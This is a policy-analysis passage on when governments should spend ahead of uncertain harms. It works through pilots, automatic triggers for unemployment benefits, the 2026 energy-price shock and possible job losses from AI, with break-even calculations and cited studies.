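A government that is unsure whether it needs a whole programme can buy part of it now and the rest once it knows more. It can also pass a law that releases the money as soon as an agreed indicator crosses a set value. Either way, most of the money stays uncommitted, and the government can still act faster than if it had done nothing.

### A pilot in the worked example

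Suppose again that the government will learn in a year whether there has been a breach. For 0.2 percent of GDP it can run a pilot now, training staff and testing the programme in one region. If there has been a breach, it can extend the programme to the whole country next year for another 0.8. Because the groundwork is in place, this late expansion avoids a loss of 3.5, compared with 2.5 without a pilot and 4 for the full programme today. The pilot's expected net benefit is

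p × (3.5 − 0.8) − 0.2 = 2.7p − 0.2

| Probability of a breach | Full programme now | Pilot now, expand if there is a breach | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.60 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 1.80 | 1.69 | 1.05 |

The pilot is better than waiting when p is above 0.17, and better than the full programme when p is below 0.62. Both figures come from applying the earlier rule, C ÷ (C + D), to each instalment separately. The pilot puts 0.2 at risk, and skipping it would cost 1.0 in a breach, so its break-even probability is 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.17. Delaying the remaining 0.8 would cost 0.5 in a breach (4 − 3.5), so its break-even probability is 0.8 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.62.

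Without a pilot, the government should wait if the probability is below 0.40 and buy everything if it is above. If a pilot is available, it should start small and hold back most of the money at many probabilities below 0.40 and at others above it. If the price of fiscal space is 1.4 instead of 1, the range of probabilities in which the pilot is best shifts to between 0.22 and 0.69.

### What makes a first stage worth buying

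A first stage is valuable only if it improves what the government can do next. If the expansion still avoided a loss of only 2.5, the pilot would be worth 1.7p − 0.2. Waiting is worth 1.5p, which is more at every probability below 1. At a probability of 0.30, the pilot is better than waiting only if it raises the loss avoided from 2.5 to above about 3.0.

Administrative capacity is often the most useful thing to fund early. *Economic Downturns* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how claims for Universal Credit, Britain's monthly payment to people on low incomes, rose from nearly 3 million in February 2020 to nearly 6 million a year later. Officials could process them without major changes because the system already worked online. The United States, by contrast, set up Pandemic Unemployment Assistance during the emergency, for the self-employed and others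 without regular unemployment insurance. Applicants at first certified their own eligibility, and states later named this as one of the main weaknesses that exposed the program to fraud.

A first stage can also shorten lead times. Designing a flood barrier and obtaining the land and permits may take years but cost little compared with building it. A government that has finished this work can start construction soon after the evidence favors building.

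A third possible gain is information, especially when the government doubts that the programme works. At a breach probability of 0.70, the full programme is worth 1.80 and the pilot 1.69. Suppose there is an even chance that the programme avoids no loss, and that the pilot would reveal this. The full programme is worth only 0.40, while the pilot is worth about 0.75 because the government would not expand a programme that had failed its test. Some programmes are hard to test this way. For example, a trial can show whether clinics can distribute a vaccine quickly, but not how many lives the vaccine would save in an epidemic that has not begun.

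A minister who proposes a pilot should be able to name the later step it will speed up or the decision its results could change. Having no date for deciding on the second stage is a bad sign, and so is paying for equipment that the full programme would not use. Even a useful pilot can be a mistake when the danger is great. At a probability of 0.80, choosing the pilot over the full programme loses 0.24 percent of GDP on average.

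### Legislating before the evidence arrives

A trigger is a rule, legislated in advance, that starts or stops spending when an indicator passes a set value. It removes the time a legislature would need to negotiate and pass a law after seeing the evidence, but it does not improve the evidence.

Agencies also need time to carry out a late decision. *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021) reports that a lapse in federal pandemic programmes in December 2020 caused about 185,000 Californians to run out of unemployment benefits early. Congress renewed the programmes within days, but these people could not claim again until March. The Progressive Policy Institute found that states failed to pay 38 percent of the benefits they owed in the first four weeks of January 2021.

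In the worked example, suppose the government relies on the noisy indicator, with 80 percent hits and 20 percent false alarms. If it has to pass a law after a year's wait, the programme avoids a loss of 2.5. If a trigger releases the money sooner, the programme avoids 3.2. The trigger's expected net benefit is

0.8 × (3.2 − 1) × p − 0.2 × 1 × (1 − p) = 1.96p − 0.2

At a probability of 0.30, the trigger is worth about 0.39 percent of GDP, compared with 0.22 for ordinary legislation and 0.20 for spending now. The trigger and legislation rely on the same indicator, so the trigger's entire advantage over legislation comes from speed.

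A reliable trigger also weakens the case for spending immediately. It raises the break-even probability for spending now from 0.31 to 0.39.

### A trigger that usually came too late

Most US states pay regular unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. In 1970, Congress created a permanent programme called Extended Benefits, which adds weeks when a state's unemployment rises far enough (National Academy of Social Insurance, *Unemployment Insurance in a Crisis Learning from Past Lessons*, 2025). The trigger uses two measures of unemployment. The insured unemployment rate counts people claiming regular benefits, while the total unemployment rate comes from a household survey and includes unemployed people who aren't claiming benefits.

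| Condition in the state | Extra weeks | Optional for states? |
|---|---|---|
| Insured rate at least 5%, and at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the past two years | 13 | No |
| Insured rate at least 6% | 13 | Yes |
| Total rate at least 6.5%, and at least 110% of its level in either of the past two years | 13 | Yes |
| Total rate at least 8%, with the same comparison | 20 | Yes |

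Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese conclude in *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization* that the programme has provided almost no timely stimulus. The compulsory condition is hard to meet. The national insured unemployment rate peaked at only 3.3 percent in the 1990–91 recession and 3.0 percent in the 2001 recession. The optional conditions are easier to meet, but many states decline to adopt them because they normally pay half the cost of the extra weeks. Up to the time of the study, no more than 11 states had the total-rate trigger in place at once, except in 2009–13, when the federal government paid the full cost. Even that trigger is slow, since national unemployment did not pass 6.5 percent until October 2008, ten months into the recession.

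The comparison with earlier years can also end the extra weeks of benefits too soon. When unemployment stays high for two years, it no longer exceeds its recent level, so the extra weeks stop during the long slumps in which people need them. Congress had to lengthen the comparison to three years after the 2008 crisis.

Another fault is that the insured rate has, since 1980, left out people who are already receiving extended benefits. During the pandemic, the rate fell as workers used up their regular benefits and moved to extensions, even though they were still out of work. In Minnesota it dropped to 4.80 percent in late 2020, below the 5 percent needed, and the state's extra weeks ended. Bell and colleagues calculate that the rate would have been 7.41 percent if it had included those people. Extended Benefits ended this way in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people had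 been receiving them.

The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would revise these triggers and pay for the extra weeks entirely from federal funds. Democrats introduced it in October and present it as preparation for job losses from AI.

### Choosing the indicator, level, persistence and size

A good indicator is published quickly, changes little when revised, and tracks the harm that the programme is meant to reduce. On these grounds, Dynan and Elmendorf (2025), in *Lessons for Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers*, prefer the unemployment rate to payroll counts or GDP. The programme itself must also not move the indicator, as Minnesota's experience shows. If the indicator falls because people have joined the programme, the trigger will end the help they joined to get.

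The trigger for spending should be set from the programme's break-even probability. If a programme costs 1 and avoids losses of 3.2, and the government has only one chance to act, spending should start at the reading where the probability of a breach reaches 1 ÷ 3.2, or about 0.31.

Triggers based on local data can cause more false alarms. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber (2022), in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, compared national and state versions of the Sahm rule, which responds to a rise of half a percentage point in unemployment. After the national rule triggered, state unemployment rose by at least another percentage point within six months in about half of cases and fell in none. After the state rule triggered, unemployment often stayed level or fell, partly because early state figures are noisy. The national rule failed to flag few of the steep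 rises that the state rule flagged.

A persistence test requires the indicator to stay past the level for some time. GAO's proposed trigger for extra Medicaid funding, the health programme for people on low incomes, would start only after employment relative to population had fallen in at least 26 states for two consecutive months, compared with a year earlier. Suppose the government in the worked example required two independent alarms instead of one, and the extra time reduced the loss avoided from 3.2 to 3.0. The hit rate would fall to 64 percent and the false-alarm rate to 4 percent, and the trigger would be worth

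0.64 × (3.0 − 1) × p − 0.04 × (1 − p) = 1.32p − 0.04

A persistence test is better than acting on one alarm if p is below 0.25, and worse if p is above it. It therefore suits rare harms, where most single alarms are false, but delays action needlessly when a breach is already likely.

The size of the response can vary with the indicator, so that little money is spent when the indicator only just crosses its threshold. The effect also depends on what the money buys at each stage. Longer unemployment benefits do little early in a recession, because few people have yet been out of work for 26 weeks. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese simulated a slump like the one after 2007 and found that even at the peak, two thirds of the unemployed had been jobless for less than 26 weeks. They therefore also propose raising the weekly payment by $50 when a state's trigger is met, which would reach everyone on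 benefits at once.

### Switching off

The rule for ending the spending deserves as much care as the rule for starting it, because a small difference in the level at which spending stops can add years of payments. The Economic Policy Institute's *Congressional decisions after the Great Recession led to cutoffs of UI aid* compares different unemployment rates at which longer benefits could have stopped, and counts the states that would still have offered them under each after Congress ended its emergency programme.

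| Year | Benefits end at 6% | Benefits end at 5.5% | Benefits end at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 27 states | 33 states | 37 states |
| 2015 | 14 states | 21 states | 29 states |
| 2016 | 7 states | 11 states | 21 states |

Some proposals require two kinds of evidence before payments stop. *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks*, from the Economic Policy Institute, requires unemployment to fall and the share of people of prime working age with a job to rise. The second condition keeps payments from stopping when unemployment falls only because people have stopped looking for work.

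Payments can also end gradually. A "soft landing" lets people already receiving extra weeks of benefits keep some or all of their remaining weeks after the indicator recovers, while under a "hard landing" everyone loses them immediately. Canada's rules resemble a soft landing because the length of a worker's benefits depends on local unemployment in the month they file a claim, and later changes in unemployment do not affect it.

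A trigger that only adds spending raises public debt over time. Blanchard (2025), in *Fiscal policy as a stabilization tool*, argues for triggers based on an economy-wide variable and discusses how to make them neutral for debt. His main example is a variable value-added tax. If the rate fell in slumps and rose in booms, the increases would rebuild some of the fiscal space the cuts had used.

### Automatic rules compared with Congress

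Extended Benefits has flaws, and Congress has extended benefits by special legislation in every recession for decades. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues tested whether better triggers would have improved on those decisions. They simulated individuals' working lives in each state and applied 18 sets of rules to the years 2001 to 2015. The simplest gave 26 extra weeks of benefits when a state's unemployment rate passed 6.5 percent. The most detailed gave 13 weeks at 5.5 percent, 26 at 6.5, 39 at 7.5 and 52 at 8.5. They also varied how the extra weeks ended and tested adding 26 or 52 weeks nationwide when the Sahm rule signaled a recession.

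Congress's benefit extensions covered about as many weeks as the four-level rule, at a similar cost, but paid more of them when jobs were scarce. Adding the Sahm rule never directed benefits to weaker labour markets, because it responds to rising unemployment, which can still be very low.

This result seriously challenges the claim that rules beat discretion, but it depends on the measure. Unemployment usually peaks late in a slump, so a comparison based on how weak the labour market was when benefits were paid favours a late response. That is a fair way to judge longer benefits, which few people need early on. It is much less useful for judging a programme that loses value with every month of delay, such as containing an epidemic. Congress was slow to act, and its emergency programmes of 1991 and 2002 began after the recessions had ended.

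The average also does not show how erratic emergency benefits were. They lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012 and again at the start of 2021. In January 2014, the maximum extension fell from 67 weeks to none. Families could not plan around such changes, and the simulation does not account for that harm. It also covers only two recessions, and Congress eventually acted in both.

In the worked example, at a breach probability of 0.30, a legislature that learned the truth within a year and always acted on it would achieve 0.45, compared with 0.39 for the trigger. It would lose this advantage if it failed to act after about one breach in seven. If it always acted on its evidence, but that evidence detected only 90 percent of breaches and gave false alarms in 10 percent of cases without one, it would achieve 0.34. Discretion is therefore better when legislators are well informed and dependable,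 or when delay does little harm.

Automatic extensions of unemployment benefits would add close to nothing to what Congress has actually spent in past recessions. But the Congressional Budget Office compares a proposed trigger with current law, which provides no emergency extension, so the whole cost appears to be new. Jonathan Gruber, a co-author of the study, told MIT News in *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance* that this accounting is in some sense why automatic triggers never pass.

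### A stabiliser for the whole economy

Dynan and Elmendorf studied a larger trigger that would send payments to households across the country. Payments would start after unemployment had risen by half a percentage point in three months. For each percentage point that unemployment was above its level before the rise, the government would pay out 1 percent of GDP at an annual rate. Payments would stop when unemployment fell below 5 percent. In the past quarter-century, this rule would have started payments only in the recessions of 2007–09 and 2020.

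Dynan and Elmendorf removed the estimated effects of the stimulus Congress passed and added those of the automatic payments. They assumed that a dollar paid to households normally raises output by 83 cents, and that inflation rises steeply once demand exceeds what the economy can produce.

| | Actual policy | Automatic payments |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus after 2007 ($ trillion) | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Unemployment, end of 2010 | 9.5% | 9.0% |
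| Stimulus after the start of the pandemic ($ trillion) | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Unemployment, end of 2021 | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Core inflation, end of 2022 | 5.2% | 3.3% |

Under the same rule, the government would have spent more in the slump after 2007, when many economists thought Congress did too little, and less in the pandemic, when many thought it did too much. Total spending across the two would have been about a quarter lower. But the extra $1.5 trillion after 2007, paid out until 2015, would have lowered unemployment by only about half a percentage point at the end of 2009, 2010 and 2011. In the pandemic, inflation would have been lower but unemployment higher.

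The inflation result also depends heavily on how strongly inflation responds to excess demand. If the response is much weaker than assumed, inflation under the automatic payments is 4.5 percent at the end of 2022 instead of 3.3. Dynan and Elmendorf also designed the rule after both recessions, when it was clear whether each response had been too large or too small, so the next recession will be a harder test.

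### How triggers go wrong

A brief false alarm has a lasting cost if the government cannot withdraw the spending it triggered. The Sahm rule's false alarm in 2024 lasted from July to September. A monthly payment could have stopped after three months, but a single large payment could not have been recovered. In the worked example, if a false alarm wastes only a quarter of the programme's cost, the trigger's value at a probability of 0.30 rises from 0.39 to 0.49. If the spending always runs for a useless second year, at twice the cost, the value falls to 0.01.

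Critics expect automatic benefits to continue too long in this way. The American Enterprise Institute's *Automatic Stimulus* (2022) examined a Senate proposal and found that, after the 2007–09 recession, it would have extended federal benefits in every state for nearly two years longer than Congress did. In a handful of states, benefits would have continued until shortly before the pandemic, when national unemployment was at its lowest since the 1960s. It is debatable whether two more years would have been excessive, since unemployment was still high in many states in 2014, but payments in a boom are hard to defend. The risk is visible in advance if a law has no condition for ending the spending, if some regions rarely meet that condition even in good years, or if the money pays for permanent staff.

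A trigger can also respond to the wrong kind of shock. Payments to households help when unemployment rises because people are spending less, but they mostly add to inflation when it rises because an oil shortage has made production more expensive. Dynan and Elmendorf cite Blanchard's estimate that changes in demand explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in unemployment over two years, which leaves 20 to 40 percent to other causes. They suggest that a future trigger could also include inflation. Before adopting any indicator, a government should list the other events that could move it and check whether the programme would help in each.

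Some shocks are visible before any indicator moves. In March 2020, it was clear that much of the economy was about to close, and Congress acted within weeks. The automatic payments would not have started until May. A trigger should therefore set a minimum response and leave the legislature free to act sooner.

That freedom also allows politicians to cancel the response. In mid-2021, nearly all Republican-led states ended federal pandemic benefits before they were due to expire in September. Those benefits had a fixed end date rather than a trigger, but states that administer a triggered programme could refuse it in the same way. Politicians are most likely to override a rule when the people who must carry it out or pay for it did not agree to it. Many states, for example, declined the optional triggers for Extended Benefits. If a government expects its successors to cancel the payments, it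 should value the trigger at less than 0.39 and consider buying more of the programme now.

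## Two current decisions worked through

This section applies the method to two real decisions disputed in 2026, for which many of the inputs are missing. One concerns support for households and firms after war in the Middle East raised energy prices. The other concerns spending ahead of large job losses from artificial intelligence (AI).

### Energy support after the war in the Middle East

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Strait of Hormuz then closed, and oil and gas prices surged around the world. Governments had to decide within weeks how much of the increase to absorb.

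The IMF's April *Fiscal Monitor* advised them to absorb little of the shock because their buffers were already low. It recommended helping only vulnerable households and viable firms, and letting domestic fuel prices follow the world market. Bankowski, Che and colleagues (2026) added in *War Shock Requires Disciplined Fiscal Reaction* that countries with little fiscal space should move money within the budget instead of borrowing.

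The IMF wanted governments to keep room in their budgets for the next shock and people to use less energy. Its fiscal director, Rodrigo Valdés, said that energy "needs to be more expensive for everybody" (Free Malaysia Today, *IMF cautions countries against broad fuel subsidies to deal with energy shock*, 2026). If many countries hold prices down at once, demand stays high and the world price rises further.

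The IMF's *The 2026 Energy Shock* (2026), a note for European finance ministers in May, estimates household losses and the cost of targeted help. The average EU household would lose about €375 in 2026, or 0.7 percent of its consumption, at the prices markets then expected, and €1,750 in a severe scenario. Fully compensating the poorest fifth of households would cost 0.03 percent of GDP at expected prices and 0.15 percent in the severe scenario.

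By the end of April, EU governments had committed an average of 0.18 percent of GDP, mostly to untargeted measures such as fuel-tax cuts. Such measures help the rich most because the rich use more energy. The richest fifth of households receive €34 of every €100 that a road-fuel subsidy saves consumers, while the poorest fifth receive €9. Bruegel's *2026 European energy crisis fiscal response tracker* (2026) counted €11.8 billion of commitments across Europe by mid-June. More than 54 percent of that money had no target group, and 86 percent encouraged people to burn more fossil fuel. By September, the IMF (2026) had recorded 1,216 policy measures in 175 countries.

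The average EU government therefore spent 0.15 percent of GDP more than it needed to compensate the poorest fifth of households. The same sum would have fully compensated them in the severe scenario.

#### The feared threshold

Household losses rise smoothly with energy prices, and a government can compensate people as the losses occur, so targeted help is hardly precautionary. The case for broader support depends on a threshold in inflation expectations. If people stop expecting inflation to fall, workers ask for higher wages and firms raise prices in advance, so inflation can continue after energy prices settle.

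In *Responding to the Energy and Food Price Shock*, Gourinchas, Gracia and colleagues (2026) accept that this danger can justify tax cuts or price caps, but only if five conditions all hold. The shock must be clearly temporary, energy prices must be feeding quickly into other prices, expectations must be at risk, the economy must not be overheating much, and the budget must have room. An IMF annex adds the condition that few other countries should be doing the same. That condition had failed by June, when Dabla-Norris, Mumssen and colleagues (2026) described governments across about 170 countries responding mainly by limiting price rises, in *The Energy Shock Is Testing Government Budgets*.

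There is some evidence for this danger. *Targeted Support, Not Subsidies, Can Best Protect People When Inflation Surges* (Britos, Maggi and colleagues, 2026) reports that inflation expectations stay above their earlier level for years after a typical surge in food and energy prices. This does not show that expectations become unanchored at some particular level. The threshold is plausible, but its location and the probability of crossing it are guesses.

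Requiring that the shock be "clearly temporary" can also delay support, because a government may learn that a shock is temporary only after the period when support would have done the most good. In April the Fund's main forecast assumed that the disruption would ease by mid-year. In late August, according to Cyprus Mail's *British energy price cap to rise 4%* (2026), the war was still pushing up British wholesale costs. A government that had budgeted for a two-month subsidy would have had to end it while the shock continued or keep paying.

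#### The argument for acting early and broadly

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, argues that withholding support also reduces fiscal space. Its *Price caps and economic stability* estimates that the war could cost the Treasury up to £8 billion a year through higher debt payments and lower tax revenue, even without a universal support package. More than a quarter of British government debt rises with inflation, which IPPR calculates could peak at 5.8 percent in a prolonged stalemate.

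IPPR proposes a temporary £2,000 cap on household energy bills, a 10p cut in fuel duty and lower speed limits. According to McLean Reid's *Iran war could cost Treasury up to £8 billion a year* (2026), IPPR estimates that the package would cost up to £5 billion a year and concludes that it would at worst be roughly neutral for the budget.

The package should be judged on how much of the £8 billion it would avoid, not on how £5 billion compares with £8 billion. It would have to avoid five eighths of the £8 billion to cover its full cost. The price of fiscal space would then hardly matter, since the government would borrow no more than it would have anyway. If the package saved the Treasury only £2.5 billion, the other £2.5 billion of borrowing would cost society £3.5 billion at a price of 1.4, and the benefits to households and firms would have to justify that cost.

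IPPR's estimate comes from a model, and costs could be much higher with a different design or a longer crisis. An earlier IPPR article, *Capping energy prices may be our best tool to fight stagflation*, puts the upfront cost of a cap at up to £20 billion.

That article also makes the main argument about the cost of delay. IPPR says Britain and Germany gained less control over inflation because they capped prices late in the 2022 energy crisis. This is some evidence that delay matters, but two countries are too few to show how much. For the average EU government, the extra 0.15 percent of GDP costs society 0.21 percent at a price of 1.4. At even odds, the rule for waiting supports spending it at once only if delay would cost at least another 0.21 percent of GDP.

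The Resolution Foundation, another British think tank, opposes universal support. Its report *The Macroeconomic Policy Outlook Q2 2026* points out that the shock is smaller than in 2022 and the economy has more slack, and warns that unfunded support could push up interest rates. Some broad schemes would preserve the incentive to save energy. In 2022 Germany subsidised only 80 percent of a household's previous or forecast use, and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Addressing the 2026 energy price crisis* proposes a discounted block of essential energy for everyone. Both designs still subsidise households that do not need help.

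#### Which inputs are known

| Input | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average EU household's loss in 2026 | €375, or €1,750 in the severe scenario | Market prices and household spending; the severe case is a scenario |
| Cost of compensating the poorest fifth | 0.03 or 0.15 percent of GDP | Calculated from those losses |
| Cost of EU measures by the end of April | 0.18 percent of GDP | Count of announced measures |
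| Price of fiscal space | 1.4 | Rough estimate from past financial crises |
| Loss that broad early support avoids | Up to about £5 billion a year for the British Treasury | Inferred from IPPR's claim of budget neutrality |
| Probability that expectations break loose | None | Guess |

The inputs to a decision on targeted help are much more certain than those for broad support. Targeted help also costs less for the same protection. Britos and colleagues calculate that consumer subsidies can cost three to six times as much as targeted transfers, and producer subsidies 14 to 22 times as much. On this evidence, European governments had good reason to pay poor households quickly and little reason to cut fuel taxes for everyone. The case for broad measures is stronger in countries that cannot identify and pay poor households, especially when food is short.

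Extra government borrowing has probably become more expensive since the spring. In October the IMF called on advanced economies and others to cut spending and deficits as government bond yields rose, according to AsiaOne's *IMF dials up calls for urgent fiscal consolidation* (2026).

IPPR's £2,000 cap should be judged separately from the cut in fuel duty, because it would cost the government money only if typical bills rose above that level. From October the regulator's own cap on a typical bill was £1,723, so IPPR's cap would have paid out nothing, whereas the duty cut would have cost money from the first day. A government could therefore pass the cap into law without the duty cut. The danger is that the cap's cost has no natural limit. Dabla-Norris and colleagues warn that oil-importing countries may be unable to finance price caps if world prices climb much further.

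Britain mostly waited at first. In the spring the chancellor said the government was using the time to work through options for targeted support (STV News, *Chancellor promises help is coming*). In July a new prime minister announced a broad measure, the removal of value-added tax from electricity bills. In August the Resolution Foundation was still urging the government to build a targeted discount worth £175 to each eligible household. Its *Government must be ready to provide targeted energy support* (2026) warns that work had to begin quickly for the scheme to be ready by January 2027. Waiting for better information about gas prices was reasonable, but the government could have built the payment system in the meantime. Without one, it may have to choose between late help and another expensive universal scheme.

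### Spending ahead of job losses from AI

The economist Martha Gimbel reports in The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* that, as of December 2025, her research with Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution had found no sign of mass disruption to the US labour market from AI. This is reassuring only to the extent that job losses would have shown up by then, and AI adoption was still at an early stage.

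In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) describe four scenarios for the United States over the next 30 years. They give no probabilities, which they consider extremely difficult to estimate. They compare federal debt in each scenario with the Congressional Budget Office's projection, in which debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056.

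| Scenario | Extra productivity growth (points a year) | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | Federal debt after 30 years (points of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 lower |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 | None | The richest fifth | 49 lower |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 | 2% | The richest fifth | 49 lower |
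| Many jobs disappear permanently | 1.0 | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49 lower |

Debt falls mainly because government spending grows more slowly than GDP. Pensions already in payment, for example, rise with prices, not wages. Slower spending growth accounts for 30 of the 39 points when everyone gains, and extra revenue for only 2. Debt falls further when the gains go to the richest fifth, who pay higher average tax rates. With permanent job losses, growth is twice as fast but debt falls no further, because Dynan and colleagues estimate a tax rate of only 15 percent on the extra capital income. If workers in the richest fifth shared those gains, debt would be 94 points lower.

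On these figures, fiscal space might be easier to obtain in the same future in which jobs are lost. But Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory, since Congress has tended to keep revenue and much of its spending stable relative to GDP. They also assume that other workers or new machines make up for the lost labour. Even if the figures are taken at face value, debt would reach at least 126 percent of GDP, and savings that build up over 30 years do little to pay for job losses in the next five.

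#### Waiting, starting small or setting a trigger

Dynan and colleagues compare three approaches, including waiting. A government that waits can target its policies at the problems that appear. But collecting data and passing laws takes time, and much of the debate about the "China shock", the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s, came after the damage was entrenched. If most of the gains from AI go to owners of capital, they may also become powerful enough to block a later response.

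The government could instead start modest programmes that would be useful in several scenarios and expand them if necessary. One candidate is a modern version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which gave training and longer unemployment benefits to workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. It also offered older workers wage insurance, which paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. The programme's authorisation has lapsed, and people who lost their jobs after June 2022 cannot claim. Another is a small public fund that buys shares.

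The third approach is to write triggers into law. Assistance would begin if unemployment stayed above a set level, and the government would start buying shares if capital's share of national income stayed above a set level. Dynan and colleagues think the cost of early programmes or triggers might not be large if the feared losses never came, but they do not estimate it.

#### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude AI models, published a framework in June that ties policy to the unemployment rate.

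| Unemployment | Main proposal | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for every American | Wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically in every state | Payments to people whose benefits have run out, rules to slow the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Income support for a large share of the workforce | Options for study, including a universal basic income and new taxes on capital or AI use |

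Anthropic sells the technology whose effects it proposes to cushion, so its advice needs the same scrutiny as an oil company's advice on fuel policy. Its warning about mass displacement also advertises what its product may be able to do, and public money for displaced workers could reduce pressure for tighter limits on developers. However, Anthropic says it is willing to pay more tax and would support rules to slow displacement once unemployment reached around 10 percent, if they applied to every firm.

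The framework argues that the investment accounts "must start before disruption is visible" because their value compounds. Anthropic concedes that the accounts would not cushion job losses that come soon.

The debt that funds the accounts compounds too, which weakens compounding as a reason to start early. Suppose shares return 5 percent a year after inflation and the government borrows at 2 percent. After ten years, a $1,000 deposit is worth $1,629 and the debt has grown to $1,219, a gain of $410. If the government starts five years later, the gain by the same date is $172. The $238 difference is largely a reward for bearing the risk that shares fall, so it is not purely a cost of delay.

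A better argument for the accounts is that they could act as insurance, since shares may do well in the same future in which wages do badly. Share prices would probably rise before unemployment did, so a government that waited for job losses would buy too late. But a government that buys now could be too early, because today's prices already reflect high hopes for AI. The IMF's April *Fiscal Monitor* lists a 20 percent fall in American shares among the risks to public debt.

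The unemployment rate may also be a poor trigger for this harm. In the scenario with permanent job losses, unemployment rises by 2 points while another 4 percent of people of working age or older leave the labour force. Starting from the 5 percent in Anthropic's first tier, unemployment would reach only about 7 percent, too low for the second tier. Anthropic also advises governments to watch participation and wages, but a law would have to include them in the trigger.

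#### The case for ordinary unemployment insurance

In May, economists at the Economic Policy Institute (2026) described their alarm about AI and jobs as "pretty low". They regard AI as one more technological shock until proven otherwise, and blame inequality mainly on employers' power over workers. They would strengthen social insurance and unions and keep unemployment low, and they are wary of programmes designed specifically for AI. They say that if they are wrong, society will have to redistribute ownership. Dynan and colleagues fear that this kind of response may become politically impossible after a long wait.

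Gimbel makes a related case in The Argument. Unemployment insurance already exists in every state, and it pays people whatever the cause of their job loss. A government that designs help for particular occupations may choose the wrong ones. A decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised against training radiologists, and the job has since become more popular than ever. Gimbel also doubts that AI explains the weak employment of young workers in exposed occupations, which Anthropic cites as an early sign. The decline began as soon as ChatGPT appeared, before firms had worked out how to use it.

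But unemployment insurance has large gaps. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, cites official figures from 2022 showing that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people did not apply for benefits. Many new graduates and freelancers do not qualify, and some states pay for only 12 weeks. The system also does little for someone who has to change occupation and accept lower pay.

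Both sides nevertheless want to repair unemployment insurance. Gimbel, the Economic Policy Institute and Anthropic disagree about how likely mass job losses are, but a better system would also help in an ordinary recession, so the case for it does not depend on that likelihood.

#### A break-even under two sets of assumptions

For a programme aimed more directly at AI, the probability does matter. Suppose the government can set up a new version of Trade Adjustment Assistance for 0.1 percent of one year's GDP, which costs society 0.14 percent at a price of 1.4 per dollar spent. Suppose the breach is a loss of 2 percent of jobs. If wages are about 60 percent of GDP and the displaced workers earned average pay, they lose 1.2 percent of GDP a year. Assume that the programme, once expanded, is worth a tenth of that lost pay after its running costs, or 0.12 percent of GDP a year. A government that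 waits pays the same set-up cost later and loses 0.12 percent of GDP for each year that help is late.

These assumptions favour early spending. Waiting delays help by three years, and half the set-up spending is useful even without AI job losses, because the programme also serves workers displaced for other reasons. A false alarm then wastes 0.07 and delay causes a loss of 0.36, so the break-even probability is 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.36), or about 0.16.

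Under the opposite assumptions, which favour waiting, Congress gets help to workers only six months later than an early programme would, and the programme has no other use. A false alarm then wastes 0.14 and delay costs 0.06, so the break-even probability is 0.14 ÷ 0.20, or 0.70.

| Value of the programme without AI job losses | Waiting delays help by six months | Waiting delays help by three years |
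|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Half its set-up cost | 0.54 | 0.16 |

The length of the delay accounts for most of the difference. Under the assumptions that favour waiting, the break-even probability is 0.70. Changing only the delay, by making it longer, lowers this to 0.28, while changing only the programme's other uses lowers it to 0.54.

Congress acted within weeks in March 2020, when the harm was sudden and obvious, but it responded slowly to the China shock, which built up over years. In the scenario where jobs disappear and new ones emerge, AI displaces one occupation after another across the whole country, which would be harder to notice than a pandemic. If job losses are gradual, a delay of years is therefore more likely than a short one.

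The value of the programme is less certain than the harm from a breach. Research consistently finds that displaced workers lose earnings for years, but the evidence on remedies is mixed. American wage insurance raised employment in the short run, but Anthropic notes that studies from Canada and Germany are less encouraging. Training works best when it prepares people for jobs that local employers need to fill. If the programme were worth only a twentieth of the lost pay, the most favourable break-even probability would rise from 0.16 to 0.28, and the actual probability of a breach is still a guess.

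A trigger could replace much of the early spending. If it reduced the delay from three years to six months, the break-even probability for starting the programme now would rise from 0.16 to 0.54, or from 0.28 to 0.70 if the programme had no other use. The trigger works only if it detects people who leave the labour force and the agencies can pay claims when it fires.

### Where early action is easier to justify

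A small early programme for displaced workers is easier to justify than early energy subsidies for everyone, even though the evidence of harm is much stronger for energy. Energy prices are visible every day, so a government that waits will quickly see them rise and can raise its payments as bills increase. Job losses that are spread across many occupations may take years to recognise, and workers who lose their careers in the meantime may never earn as much again.

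A false alarm also does less harm in the AI case, provided the programme is small. Training and wage insurance can help people who lose their jobs for other reasons, whereas an unnecessary fuel-tax cut uses up borrowing capacity and encourages people to burn scarce fuel. A government may also have more fiscal space in the AI case, though this is less certain. An energy shock raises interest rates and lowers growth just when a government wants to borrow, while AI might destroy jobs and enlarge the tax base at the same time.

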